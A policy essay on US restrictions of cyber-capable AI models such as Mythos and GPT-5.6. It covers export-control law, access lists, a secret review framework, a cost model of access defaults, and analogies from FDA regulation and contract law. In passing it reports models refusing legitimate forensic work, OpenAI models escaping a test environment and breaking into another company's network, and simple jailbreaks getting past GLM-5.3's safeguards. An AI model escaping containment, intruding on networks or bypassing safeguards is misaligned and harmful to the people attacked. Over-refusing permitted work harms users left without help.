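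Whether the tests settle the matter depends on the purpose of the controls. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere. Anthropic's results would then count heavily against the directive. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous capability is enough to justify restriction, even if other models share it. Hoefer takes the second approach seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But nearly every frontier model has some capability that officials could call sensitive. If the US government had applied this approach consistently, it would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well, and it did not.

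Officials may also have had a reason they did not give. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the government never raised this with it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials worried Anthropic had given the model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If links to China were the main concern, the jailbreak dispute explains only part of the decision.

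### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a license requirement on a single company immediately, without the usual public comment. Commerce had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets it require a license when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

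Both grounds require an export, and it is not obvious that there was one. When someone abroad uses Claude, the model's weights stay on the servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown interprets the bill as a sign that Congress thought Commerce lacked the power it used in June.

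The directive covered foreign nationals in the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home countries. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face, and strongest for the weights. But a control on the weights would not cover ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Commerce could argue instead that some of the model's outputs, such as attack code, count as controlled technology. To justify blocking all foreign use on that basis, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those outputs, which was in dispute.

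The directive's scope raises another doubt. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's license requirement applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for such a broad requirement, though it accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge on June 23 to vacate the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and the law leaves courts little room to review export controls in any case.

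### Access by list

On June 26, Lutnick replaced the block on Mythos 5 with a list of exempt organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter dropped the license requirement for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Because the exemption included foreign employees, Anthropic no longer had to sort these customers' users by nationality and only had to check that the customer was on the list.

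An organization not listed in the annex still had no access to the model, even if it employed only Americans. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor found that many users still did not know when they would get access.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again before Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for general use. This order makes sense if officials trusted the chosen recipients more than they trusted any safeguard. Everyone else had to wait longer for the safer product.

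OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies the same day under a similar arrangement, but no directive required it. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

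Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. In its launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a staff memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI executives told WIRED, for *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, that the company sent officials a list and got feedback on it, but that they could not explain how the White House reached its decisions. A customer that the White House left off would have had no reasons to respond to, because OpenAI, its only contact, did not know them.

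OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It cooperated because it considered this the fastest route to a broad release. The Center for American Progress suspects that OpenAI acted less voluntarily, and argues that the controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI's conduct fits either explanation, since it would have agreed whether it feared a directive or wanted good relations with Washington. On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

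### Who paid for the June defaults

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

The most immediate harm was to customers, who lost access for almost three weeks to a product they had been using, though no one suspected them of anything. The directive also cut off foreign defenders, including the European Union, which had secured an offer of access to Mythos only days before, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

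Some of the harm outlasted the controls. To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which affects programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute. When it blocks a Fable 5 request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce false flags.

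After June 12, Anthropic needed officials' agreement to resume, whereas before then officials had needed a reason to intervene. Commerce could leave the restriction in place by doing nothing, so Anthropic had to take all the first steps. The company reviewed the report, built the classifier and joined what Semafor describes as intense daily talks. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing.

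In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators argued that the damage went further. They warned that customers and allies who cannot predict whether a US model will stay available will plan around it, perhaps by adopting Chinese models. They noted that shares in one Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June 12 suspension, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Their other example is more concrete. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network, and the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because US frontier models refused too much of the forensic work. This example concerns a different kind of default, since the refusals came from developers' own safeguards, although the senators suggest that labs may be overcorrecting out of fear of the government.

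These events don't show whether the restrictions were worth it. No one has published a count of the flaws that defenders failed to fix while the models were off, or evidence that the shutdown prevented an attack. The suspension was also short and affected a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so it is a poor guide to how the same rule would work over a year or against a developer on better terms with the administration.

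### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The executive order's 60-day deadline was August 1. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went over the finished version with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would see the details.

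The public therefore does not know the current default. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) lists what the administration has not disclosed, including which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are and who the trusted partners are. However, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported an exemption for cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. If they are right, developers can still release those models without review.

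Keeping the rules secret puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The White House mostly left them out of its briefings, so they have to guess at the rules, while a large lab that has read them can plan a launch around them. The Center for American Progress also worries about favoritism. It points out that, without public rules, an administration could secretly make one political party's national committee a trusted partner and not the other's, though it does not allege that this has happened.

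On September 9, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some portions, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of its reviews. The best argument for secrecy, which The Next Web gives but the administration had not made in public, is that a published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what reviewers check. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide who conducts a review, how long it takes or how a company can contest the result.

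Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies, and then sued. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The index lists a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged internal records.

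The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government appears to have still been refusing at the start of December. A developer outside the briefings still had no published threshold to compare its next model against, and a hospital had no published way to ask to become a trusted partner.

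## Weighing wrongful denial against wrongful access

Even without figures on the June restrictions, adding up the expected losses from each default can show which figures would matter most.

### Expected loss under each default

Take a period of W weeks and a group of defenders who would all use a capability if they had it. Under denial by default, a defender who never applies loses the benefit for the whole period. One who applies loses it during the review, and loses the rest of the period too if the reviewer wrongly refuses. On average, each defender loses this many weeks:

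Weeks lost = (1 − a) × W + a × (T + r × (W − T))

Here, a is the share of defenders who apply, T is the review time, and r is the share of legitimate applicants the reviewer refuses.

Attackers want the capability as well. Suppose n of them try to get it each week. Those who succeed keep access for S weeks before the developer detects them, and each commits one misuse a week, which does harm H. Under denial, only a share q of them get through the vetting. Under access by default, all of them get in, and the developer also cuts off a share u of the defenders by mistake. If those mistakes are spread evenly over the period, each one costs a defender half of it on average. With D defenders who each avoid losses of b for every week of access, the totals are:

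Loss under denial = D × b × (weeks lost) + q × n × W × S × H

Loss under access = D × b × u × W/2 + n × W × S × H

The example below uses invented numbers, chosen so that the two defaults come out nearly equal and it is easy to see what decides between them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| W | Length of the period | 26 weeks |
| D | Defenders who would use the capability | 1,000 |
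| b | Loss each defender avoids per week of access | $2,000 |
| a | Share of defenders who apply | 40% |
| T | Review time | 2 weeks |
| r | Share of legitimate applicants wrongly refused | 10% |
| u | Share of defenders wrongly cut off under access by default | 5% |
| n | Attackers who try to get access each week | 1 |
| q | Share of attackers wrongly approved under denial | 10% |
| S | Time until the developer detects an attacker | 2 weeks |
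| H | Harm from one misuse | $750,000 |

Under denial by default, the average defender loses 17.4 of the 26 weeks, which costs defenders $34.7 million altogether. Misuse by wrongly approved attackers adds $3.9 million, for a total of $38.6 million. Under access by default, misuse costs $39 million and wrongful cutoffs cost $1.3 million, for a total of $40.3 million. Denial by default therefore costs about $1.7 million less.

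Most of the loss under denial comes from defenders who don't apply. They account for $31.2 million, compared with $1.6 million for waiting and $1.9 million for wrongful refusals. If the developer made every review instant, the loss would fall by $1.4 million. If it raised the share of defenders who apply from 40% to 50%, the loss would fall by $4.3 million.

With the other numbers held fixed, access by default becomes better if fewer than 36% of defenders apply, if reviews take longer than 4.3 weeks, or if one misuse does less than about $714,000 of harm. Each limit depends on the other numbers. If 80% of defenders apply, for instance, reviews can take about 15 weeks before access by default becomes better. The next table gives the break-even harm, above which denial by default is better.

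| Share of defenders who apply | Break-even harm, two-week review | Break-even harm, eight-week review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $991,000 | $1,014,000 |
| 40% | $714,000 | $806,000 |
| 80% | $345,000 | $529,000 |

The smaller the share of eligible people who apply, the less review time matters. A developer that publishes a two-day review target for a program few hospitals know about does little to reduce wrongful denial overall.

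### How much access is worth to a defender

A single value for b hides large differences between defenders. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Other users got less. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, saw a false positive rate of about 30% with Mythos and two other models, although the rate fell as the company gave the model more training on the environment it was searching. The lead developer of Curl, a widely used open-source data transfer tool, got one low-severity bug and several false positives.

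If the defenders who would gain least are also the ones who don't apply, the example overstates the harm from denial. A well-run project with clean code may fit that description, but a hospital is less likely to, because it may fail to apply simply for lack of staff to fill in the form.

Some defenders also protect people who never apply for access. Anthropic chose the 150 or so organizations in its June expansion partly because many of them maintain code that others rely on, and it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A developer that admits a few such suppliers can therefore keep the losses from denying other applicants well below what the share denied would suggest. But suppliers cannot fix a hospital's badly configured network, so a hospital denied access would still bear some loss.

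### Very large and irreversible harm

H is an average, so a rare disaster can dominate it. Suppose one misuse in 10,000 causes $10 billion of damage. That adds $1 million to H, bringing it to $1.75 million, and denial is then better even if no defender ever applies. If the chance is one in a million, the disaster adds only $10,000 and changes almost nothing. Nobody has enough experience with these capabilities to tell those two probabilities apart, so anyone who justifies denial by the risk of a disaster is guessing at how likely it is.

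Wrongful denial could also lead to disaster. A power company without access might miss the flaw that lets an attacker shut down the grid. Anyone who counts possible disasters from wrongful access should also count those from wrongful denial, which may be of similar size.

Events since powerful open-weight models appeared give some idea of the scale of harm. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, has strong hacking abilities, and anyone can download its weights. In October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month with little public evidence of change. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still mostly stands by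 his argument but says he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. The disclosures are hard to interpret, because a rise in reported flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them. So far the evidence fits frequent, damaging incidents better than a collapse, but a few months of evidence can't rule out a rare disaster.

Another reason for a developer to deny access at first is that it can grant access later but cannot undo an attack. This reason is strongest for open weights, which a developer can never withdraw, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Even with a hosted model, closing an account does not recover stolen data or erase an exploit the attacker has saved.

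Denying access at first is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime and acts on it. Denial also does some irreversible harm, because a defender who gets access in the sixth month has already gone five months without it.

### A head start that runs out

Denying access protects people only while attackers have no good substitute. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview at first because it thought attackers might gain more from such models in the short term, while defenders would gain more in the long term. How long the restriction was worth keeping depended on how soon others caught up.

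Anthropic has overestimated how long other companies would take to catch up with Mythos at hacking. In April it expected another company to need six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within weeks, AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in two of ten runs, against three of ten for Mythos. Defenders still had a head start, because OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and kept safeguards on it. They lose that head start when attackers can get a comparable model without effective safeguards.

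On June 2, Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Z.ai announced one sooner than that, GLM-5.3, on August 14. It delayed the public release of the model's weights by two weeks while selected security partners got access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By September 29, Anthropic had published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques.

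This was less than four months after the June estimate and less than six after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's prediction was about many companies, so one model from one lab does not fully test it, though an attacker needs only one capable model.

Other measurements point to a similar gap, and Anthropic had no part in them:

- AISI found in July that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025.
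- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, matched the cyber capabilities of that June model to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, using an index from the research group Epoch AI.

Four to seven months therefore looks like a better planning figure than six to 12, although AISI cautions that the gap may change.

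To include this catch-up in the calculation, let G be the number of weeks until attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere. After week G, an attacker whom the developer refuses uses the other model, so denial prevents no further misuse, and G replaces W in the misuse terms. Attacks with the other model happen under either default, so they don't affect the comparison.

With the same invented numbers, suppose a developer keeps its default for 52 weeks. If no equivalent model appears in that time, denial costs $75.8 million and access by default costs $80.6 million. If one appears at week 26, denial costs $71.9 million and access by default costs $41.6 million. Over the full year, denial costs less than access by default only if attackers have no substitute for more than about 48 weeks, or about 24 weeks if each misuse does twice as much harm. A developer that expects a six-month head start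 therefore has a much better case for denying access for six months than for denying it indefinitely.

This assumes that defenders without access can't use the rival model either. Z.ai made the opposite case for GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, as Baptista and Chen reported. A bank with its own security lab may well be able to run GLM-5.3. If every defender could do so from week 26, their losses would stop then and denial would again be slightly better. But a hospital with two security staff would face attackers using the open model before it had anyone who could use it.

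Defenders also need time after they get access. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, since Mythos-class models find so many of them. Suppose a hospital needs ten weeks to fix its systems and gets access in week 20 of a 26-week head start. It will finish four weeks after the head start ends. Earlier access is therefore worth more than later access, and a constant b understates the harm of a long review.

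A fix can also help attackers until users install it, as the Mythos tests showed, and an open-weight model can now do the same work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped and used GLM-5.3 to turn them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The most capable closed models are still improving, so newer capabilities bring new head starts. AISI disabled the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and had them attack its hardest simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Denying access to those two models may be justified even after it is no longer justified for the capabilities models had in April.

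### Errors that reviewers can see

So far, a dollar lost through wrongful denial has counted the same as a dollar lost through wrongful access. Reviewers have reason to weigh them differently. If an approved user attacks a hospital, there may be records of the account, the identity check and the decision someone at the developer made to approve that user. Investigators of a break-in at a hospital that never had access may find the flaw the attackers used, but they have little reason to ask whether Mythos would have found it first, and the developer has no file on the hospital if it never applied.

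A reviewer who noticed only a tenth of defenders' losses would put the break-even harm in the first example at about $71,000 instead of $714,000. If the harm fell between those two figures, the reviewer would choose denial even though access by default would do less damage overall.

Economists have made this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades. The agency makes a Type I error if it approves a drug that doesn't work and a Type II error if it rejects one that does. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that some victims of a bad drug can be identified and newspapers write about them, while patients who die for lack of a good drug go unnoticed, in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center likewise attributes excessive caution to regulators' fear of being held responsible for products they approve.

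In 1973, Sam Peltzman tried to measure wrongful denial, the less visible error. US law already required drug makers to show that new drugs were safe. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress amended the law in 1962 to require proof that they also worked. In Peltzman's data, new chemical entities (drugs built on a compound not previously marketed) averaged 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) summarizes his findings: the amendments and the FDA's enforcement of them halved the number of new drugs without reducing the share that were ineffective. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

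Peltzman's results are open to dispute. The number of new drugs might have fallen for other reasons, which is why economists later compared the US with Britain, where the amendments did not apply. His approach also assumes that consumers can judge a drug's effectiveness, which Reason expected the FDA's defenders to question. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the paper two years later in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. A Cato Institute essay on the wider dispute concedes that there is no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily, and describes an "exceedingly chilly" reception for attempts to find out.

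Mulligan (2022) supports part of Peltzman's case in *Peltzman Revisited*. He finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. He also argues that a complete accounting of FDA regulation must include the potentially unsafe treatments outside the agency's reach that people use before an approved one exists. Similarly, defenders who can't get Mythos may turn to a model with weak safeguards.

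The claim about blame has less support than Peltzman's numbers. It is an inference from incentives, and many who make it, including FEE, Cato and Mercatus, generally favor less regulation. The UCLA Anderson Review notes that the FDA already accepts a greater risk of failure for seriously ill patients with few other options. However, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) reports that the first approach to trial design in the agency's draft is to calibrate the trial to its Type I error rate, which points to a continuing focus on wrongful approval.

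### A threshold that follows the stakes

A more careful way to compare the errors is to give each a cost and choose the approval rule that minimizes the total. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, did this for drugs aimed at 25 leading causes of death in the US. With even odds that a drug works, their expected cost is:

Expected cost = ½ × (N × (c₁ × α + c₂ × β) + m × (c₁ + γ × N × c₂))

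N is the number of patients with the disease, and m is the number of subjects in each arm of the trial. The chance of approving an ineffective drug is α, and the chance of rejecting an effective one is β. The costs per patient of those two errors are c₁ and c₂. The last part of the model covers harm during the trial, when some subjects take an ineffective drug and everyone else waits for an effective one. With γ set at 0.00004, the delay from a trial with 1,000 subjects in each arm costs 4% as much as rejecting the drug outright.

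Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used data on death and disability to estimate the harm from each kind of error. They set the harm of approving an ineffective drug (c₁) at 0.07 for every drug, based on the side effects of medical treatment. The harm of rejecting an effective drug (c₂) ranged from 0.04 for chronic kidney disease to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer. The conventional rule allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that the best figure was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which does far more harm than the side effects of treatment, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

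The conventional rule was thus too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 results and too lenient for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. If the same holds for access programs, a developer should expect the right amount of vetting to differ between capabilities and between groups of defenders, even when the chance of a mistake is the same.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran the calculation backwards to find what harms would justify the existing rule. A trial with the 2.5% rule and a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug would be best for a disease with a severity of 0.02 and about 17,500 patients, which is milder than any disease on their list. Outsiders could do the same with an access program if the developer published its application rate, review times and error rates. In the invented example, a developer that chooses denial is acting as if one misuse does at least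 $714,000 of harm, and outsiders could ask it to justify that figure.

Access to Mythos differs from access to drugs in who takes the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer can choose to accept a drug's side effects, which is much of the reason the threshold for such drugs is lenient. A hospital that wants Mythos can't accept the risk of misuse on behalf of the strangers an attacker would harm. High stakes for a defender therefore justify faster review and more help with applying, but they justify looser vetting only if the extra benefit exceeds the extra harm to strangers.

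Unlike an ineffective drug, which has the same chance of passing each trial, a criminal who learns which documents a reviewer accepts can improve his chances, so a developer can't treat q as fixed. The incentives to apply also differ. A drug maker stands to earn a great deal from approval and will usually pay for the trials, while a hospital may not apply for a tool that would prevent an attack it doesn't know is coming. The closest equivalent in medicine is a drug that nobody develops because approval costs too much, a loss Peltzman tried to count.

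Unlike the FDA, developers earn money from the users they approve. That incentive could offset some of the bias toward denial when the applicant is a large customer, but it would do little for a small hospital.

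## Which party a default forces to disclose

Different parties have the figures missing from that calculation. A hospital knows what it would do with Mythos and how well it could secure it. Anthropic knows what the model can do, and an intelligence agency may know who is planning an attack. Whoever loses under a default has a reason to explain why it should not apply, so the choice of default helps determine whose information reaches the decision-maker.

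### Defaults to keep and defaults to escape

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner worked out this idea for contracts in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). No contract covers everything that might happen, so courts fill the gaps with default rules. A default can copy the term most parties would have written, which saves them from writing it. Some defaults seemed harsher than the parties would have wanted, and Ayres and Gertner called these penalty defaults, as Karkkainen recounts in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006).

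According to the encyclopedia entry *Contract Law*, lawmakers choose a "majoritarian" default, which matches what most parties want, so that most parties will keep it. They choose a penalty default so that the parties will replace it. To replace it, the party hurt by the default has to raise the subject, which reveals something the other side did not know. Ayres and Gertner thought penalty defaults most useful when one party knows of an unusual risk and would profit from keeping quiet about it.

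### The miller and the carrier

Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late with a crankshaft that a mill needed to run, and the miller sued for his lost profits. The court held that he could not recover them unless the carrier had known of the special circumstances that made delay so costly. The resulting rule, which courts in common-law countries still follow, limits damages to losses that arise "according to the usual course of things" or that both parties could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract (quoted in Bebchuk and Shavell 1991, *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*).

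An invented example shows how the rule gets the miller to disclose his potential loss. A hundred customers each send one parcel. A late delivery would cost 90 of them £10 each and the other ten, who are millers, £200 each. With ordinary care, carriers deliver one parcel in ten late. Special care costs them an extra £5 per parcel and reduces late deliveries to one in 100. Carriage otherwise costs £3 per parcel, and competition holds prices down to carriers' expected costs, including damages. Negotiating special terms costs a customer £2.50.

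Special care is worth buying for a miller because it avoids £18 of expected loss, compared with only 90 pence for any other customer. The table gives each customer's total expected cost, including any loss the carrier does not have to repay.

| Customer | Stays silent, full damages | Stays silent, *Hadley* rule | Declares a £200 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | £5.90 | £4.00 | £12.50 |
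| Miller | £5.90 | £23.00 | £12.50 |

If carriers owed full damages by default, a miller who said nothing would pay the same £5.90 as everyone else and still recover his £200. Speaking up would more than double his cost, so he would keep quiet. The carrier would then handle the crankshaft like any other parcel, and ordinary customers would each pay £1.90 extra to cover the millers' losses.

Under the *Hadley* rule, a miller who says nothing pays £4 for carriage and can expect to lose another £19, which the carrier does not have to compensate. He is better off declaring the potential loss and paying for special care. The total cost of the 100 deliveries falls from £590 to £485.

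The *Hadley* rule works here partly because negotiation is fairly expensive and millers are rare. If special terms cost only £1, ordinary customers would find it worthwhile to prove their low stakes under the full-damages rule, so carriers would learn which customers were millers under either default. But 90 people would have to negotiate under the full-damages rule, compared with ten under *Hadley*. If most customers were millers, the *Hadley* rule would instead make most people negotiate.

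An ordinary customer also has no reason to pose as a miller, since the lie would raise his cost from £4 to £12.50. The carrier can therefore believe its customers without investigating, unlike a company that asks applicants whether they are criminals.

### Whether contract law has any penalty defaults

The same example shows why *Hadley* is hard to classify as a type of default. The rule penalizes 10 millers, but the other 90 customers would have chosen it anyway, so a court that only wanted to follow most parties' wishes would have reached the same result.

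Eric Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, denied that contract law contains any penalty defaults. In an earlier encyclopedia entry, *Contract Remedies* (Posner, 1997), he found that ambiguities weaken the standard argument that the *Hadley* rule gets parties to reveal information.

Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that penalty defaults do exist and that the law should have them. He also replied to the economist Eric Maskin, who had asked whether such rules had any theoretical rationale. Ayres read Maskin as claiming that they are inefficient. All three papers appeared in a symposium on default rules in the *Florida State University Law Review* (volume 33, number 3).

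Ayres and Posner had already disagreed about how much economics could tell lawmakers. In *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship*, Ayres argued that lawmakers can often work out which problem matters most in a particular setting, such as a promisor's ignorance, and choose a default to address it. He called their disagreement "largely an empirical one". The *Hadley* dispute is also largely empirical. Settling it would require knowing how many customers have unusual stakes and how many of them disclose them because of the rule, and a judge's opinion contains neither figure.

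Posner's objection matters less than Maskin's to anyone designing a new rule. Even if no court ever adopted a penalty default on purpose, a legislature or a company still could, and it would need to know whether the party it penalizes will disclose what it knows.

The penalty also does not have to be as harsh as possible. In the same symposium, Oren Bar-Gill modeled competing sellers and buyers with many different levels of loss. He found that when communication is easy, the best default cap on damages is well above the average buyer's loss, because a higher cap means fewer buyers have to tell the seller that their losses would exceed it.

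### When the better-informed party stays silent

In the example, the miller speaks up because it saves him £10.50. If negotiating special terms cost more than £13 instead of £2.50, he would keep quiet and bear the risk. The default would still penalize him, but it would not get him to disclose anything.

He may also stay silent because the carrier might raise his price once it learns how much he depends on prompt delivery, especially if it is the only carrier in his town. An extra £2 on each of his next six deliveries would cost him £12, which is more than he gained by speaking. Competition between carriers prevents this in the example, but many real markets are less competitive.

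Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, found a less obvious reason for customers to stay silent. The loss from a breach is uncertain, though the standard theory treats it as certain. A customer who is more likely than others to suffer a very large loss may also be more likely to suffer an ordinary one, and asking for full cover reveals both facts.

This can happen in a version of the example with no special care and the same £10 cap. A late parcel costs an ordinary customer £10 half the time and nothing otherwise. It costs a riskier customer £10 nine times in ten and £30 otherwise. With 90 ordinary and ten risky customers, each customer who stays silent pays £3.55. A risky customer also expects 20 pence of uncovered loss, for a total of £3.75. If he reveals his risk and gets full cover, he pays £4.20. He is better off silent even if disclosure is free, because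 the ordinary customers subsidize him.

In the follow-up, *Hadley Reprise*, Adler agreed with his critics that a penalty default can efficiently get people to identify themselves, perhaps in a broad range of circumstances. But he claimed that it does so in a narrower range "than previously understood".

A hospital applying for access could face the problem Adler described, although he wrote only about contracts. Its best argument for needing the tool may be that it has old equipment, unpatched systems and too few staff, but these facts also suggest that it would struggle to keep the tool secure. The IAPS report would have developers weigh both the applicant's need (criticality) and its ability to secure the tool (maturity), so an honest description of need could count against the hospital. A hospital that understood this might overstate how well it is run, or not apply.

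The penalty also has to fall on the party with the information. The main example in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) is the rule that courts read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. In theory, this penalty should push insurers to write clearly. But Boardman argues that if it falls on all insurers equally, and their customers pay for it through higher premiums, no single insurer has much reason to avoid it. She concludes that such doctrines fit the description of a penalty default very well but make poor policy.

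### Harsh fallbacks in environmental law

Karkkainen extended the theory from contracts to regulation, where a firm bargains with an agency instead of another firm. A legislature sets a harsh rule and lets firms escape it if they produce an acceptable alternative. To win approval, a firm has to disclose what it knows. It may also have to do new research, which helps when the firm is better placed than the agency to do it.

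His clearest example is Proposition 65, which California voters adopted in 1986. A business that exposes people to a listed carcinogen or reproductive toxin must give them "clear and reasonable warning" or face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The statute does not define an adequate warning, and private citizens can sue, so a polluter that advertises its emissions in the newspaper may still lose in court if the advertisement reached the wrong neighborhoods.

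A business can avoid the duty to warn by proving that the exposure poses no significant risk, which for carcinogens means no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. Many ordinary plants lack the scientific expertise to prove this, but a state agency can set a numerical limit for each chemical, and a business that stays below the limit is protected from lawsuits. Industry therefore wanted the agency to set limits and gave it toxicity data. Under conventional regulation, the same firms would have had reason to hide that data, since it could only lead to new restrictions.

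California set nearly 300 limits this way, much faster than conventional regulators had. David Roe, who helped write Proposition 65, credits the law with an 85% fall in the state's air emissions of carcinogens from 1988 to 1997, compared with 50% nationally. But Roe is not a neutral judge, and other policies were also reducing emissions at the time, so the number of limits is better evidence that the penalty prompted disclosure.

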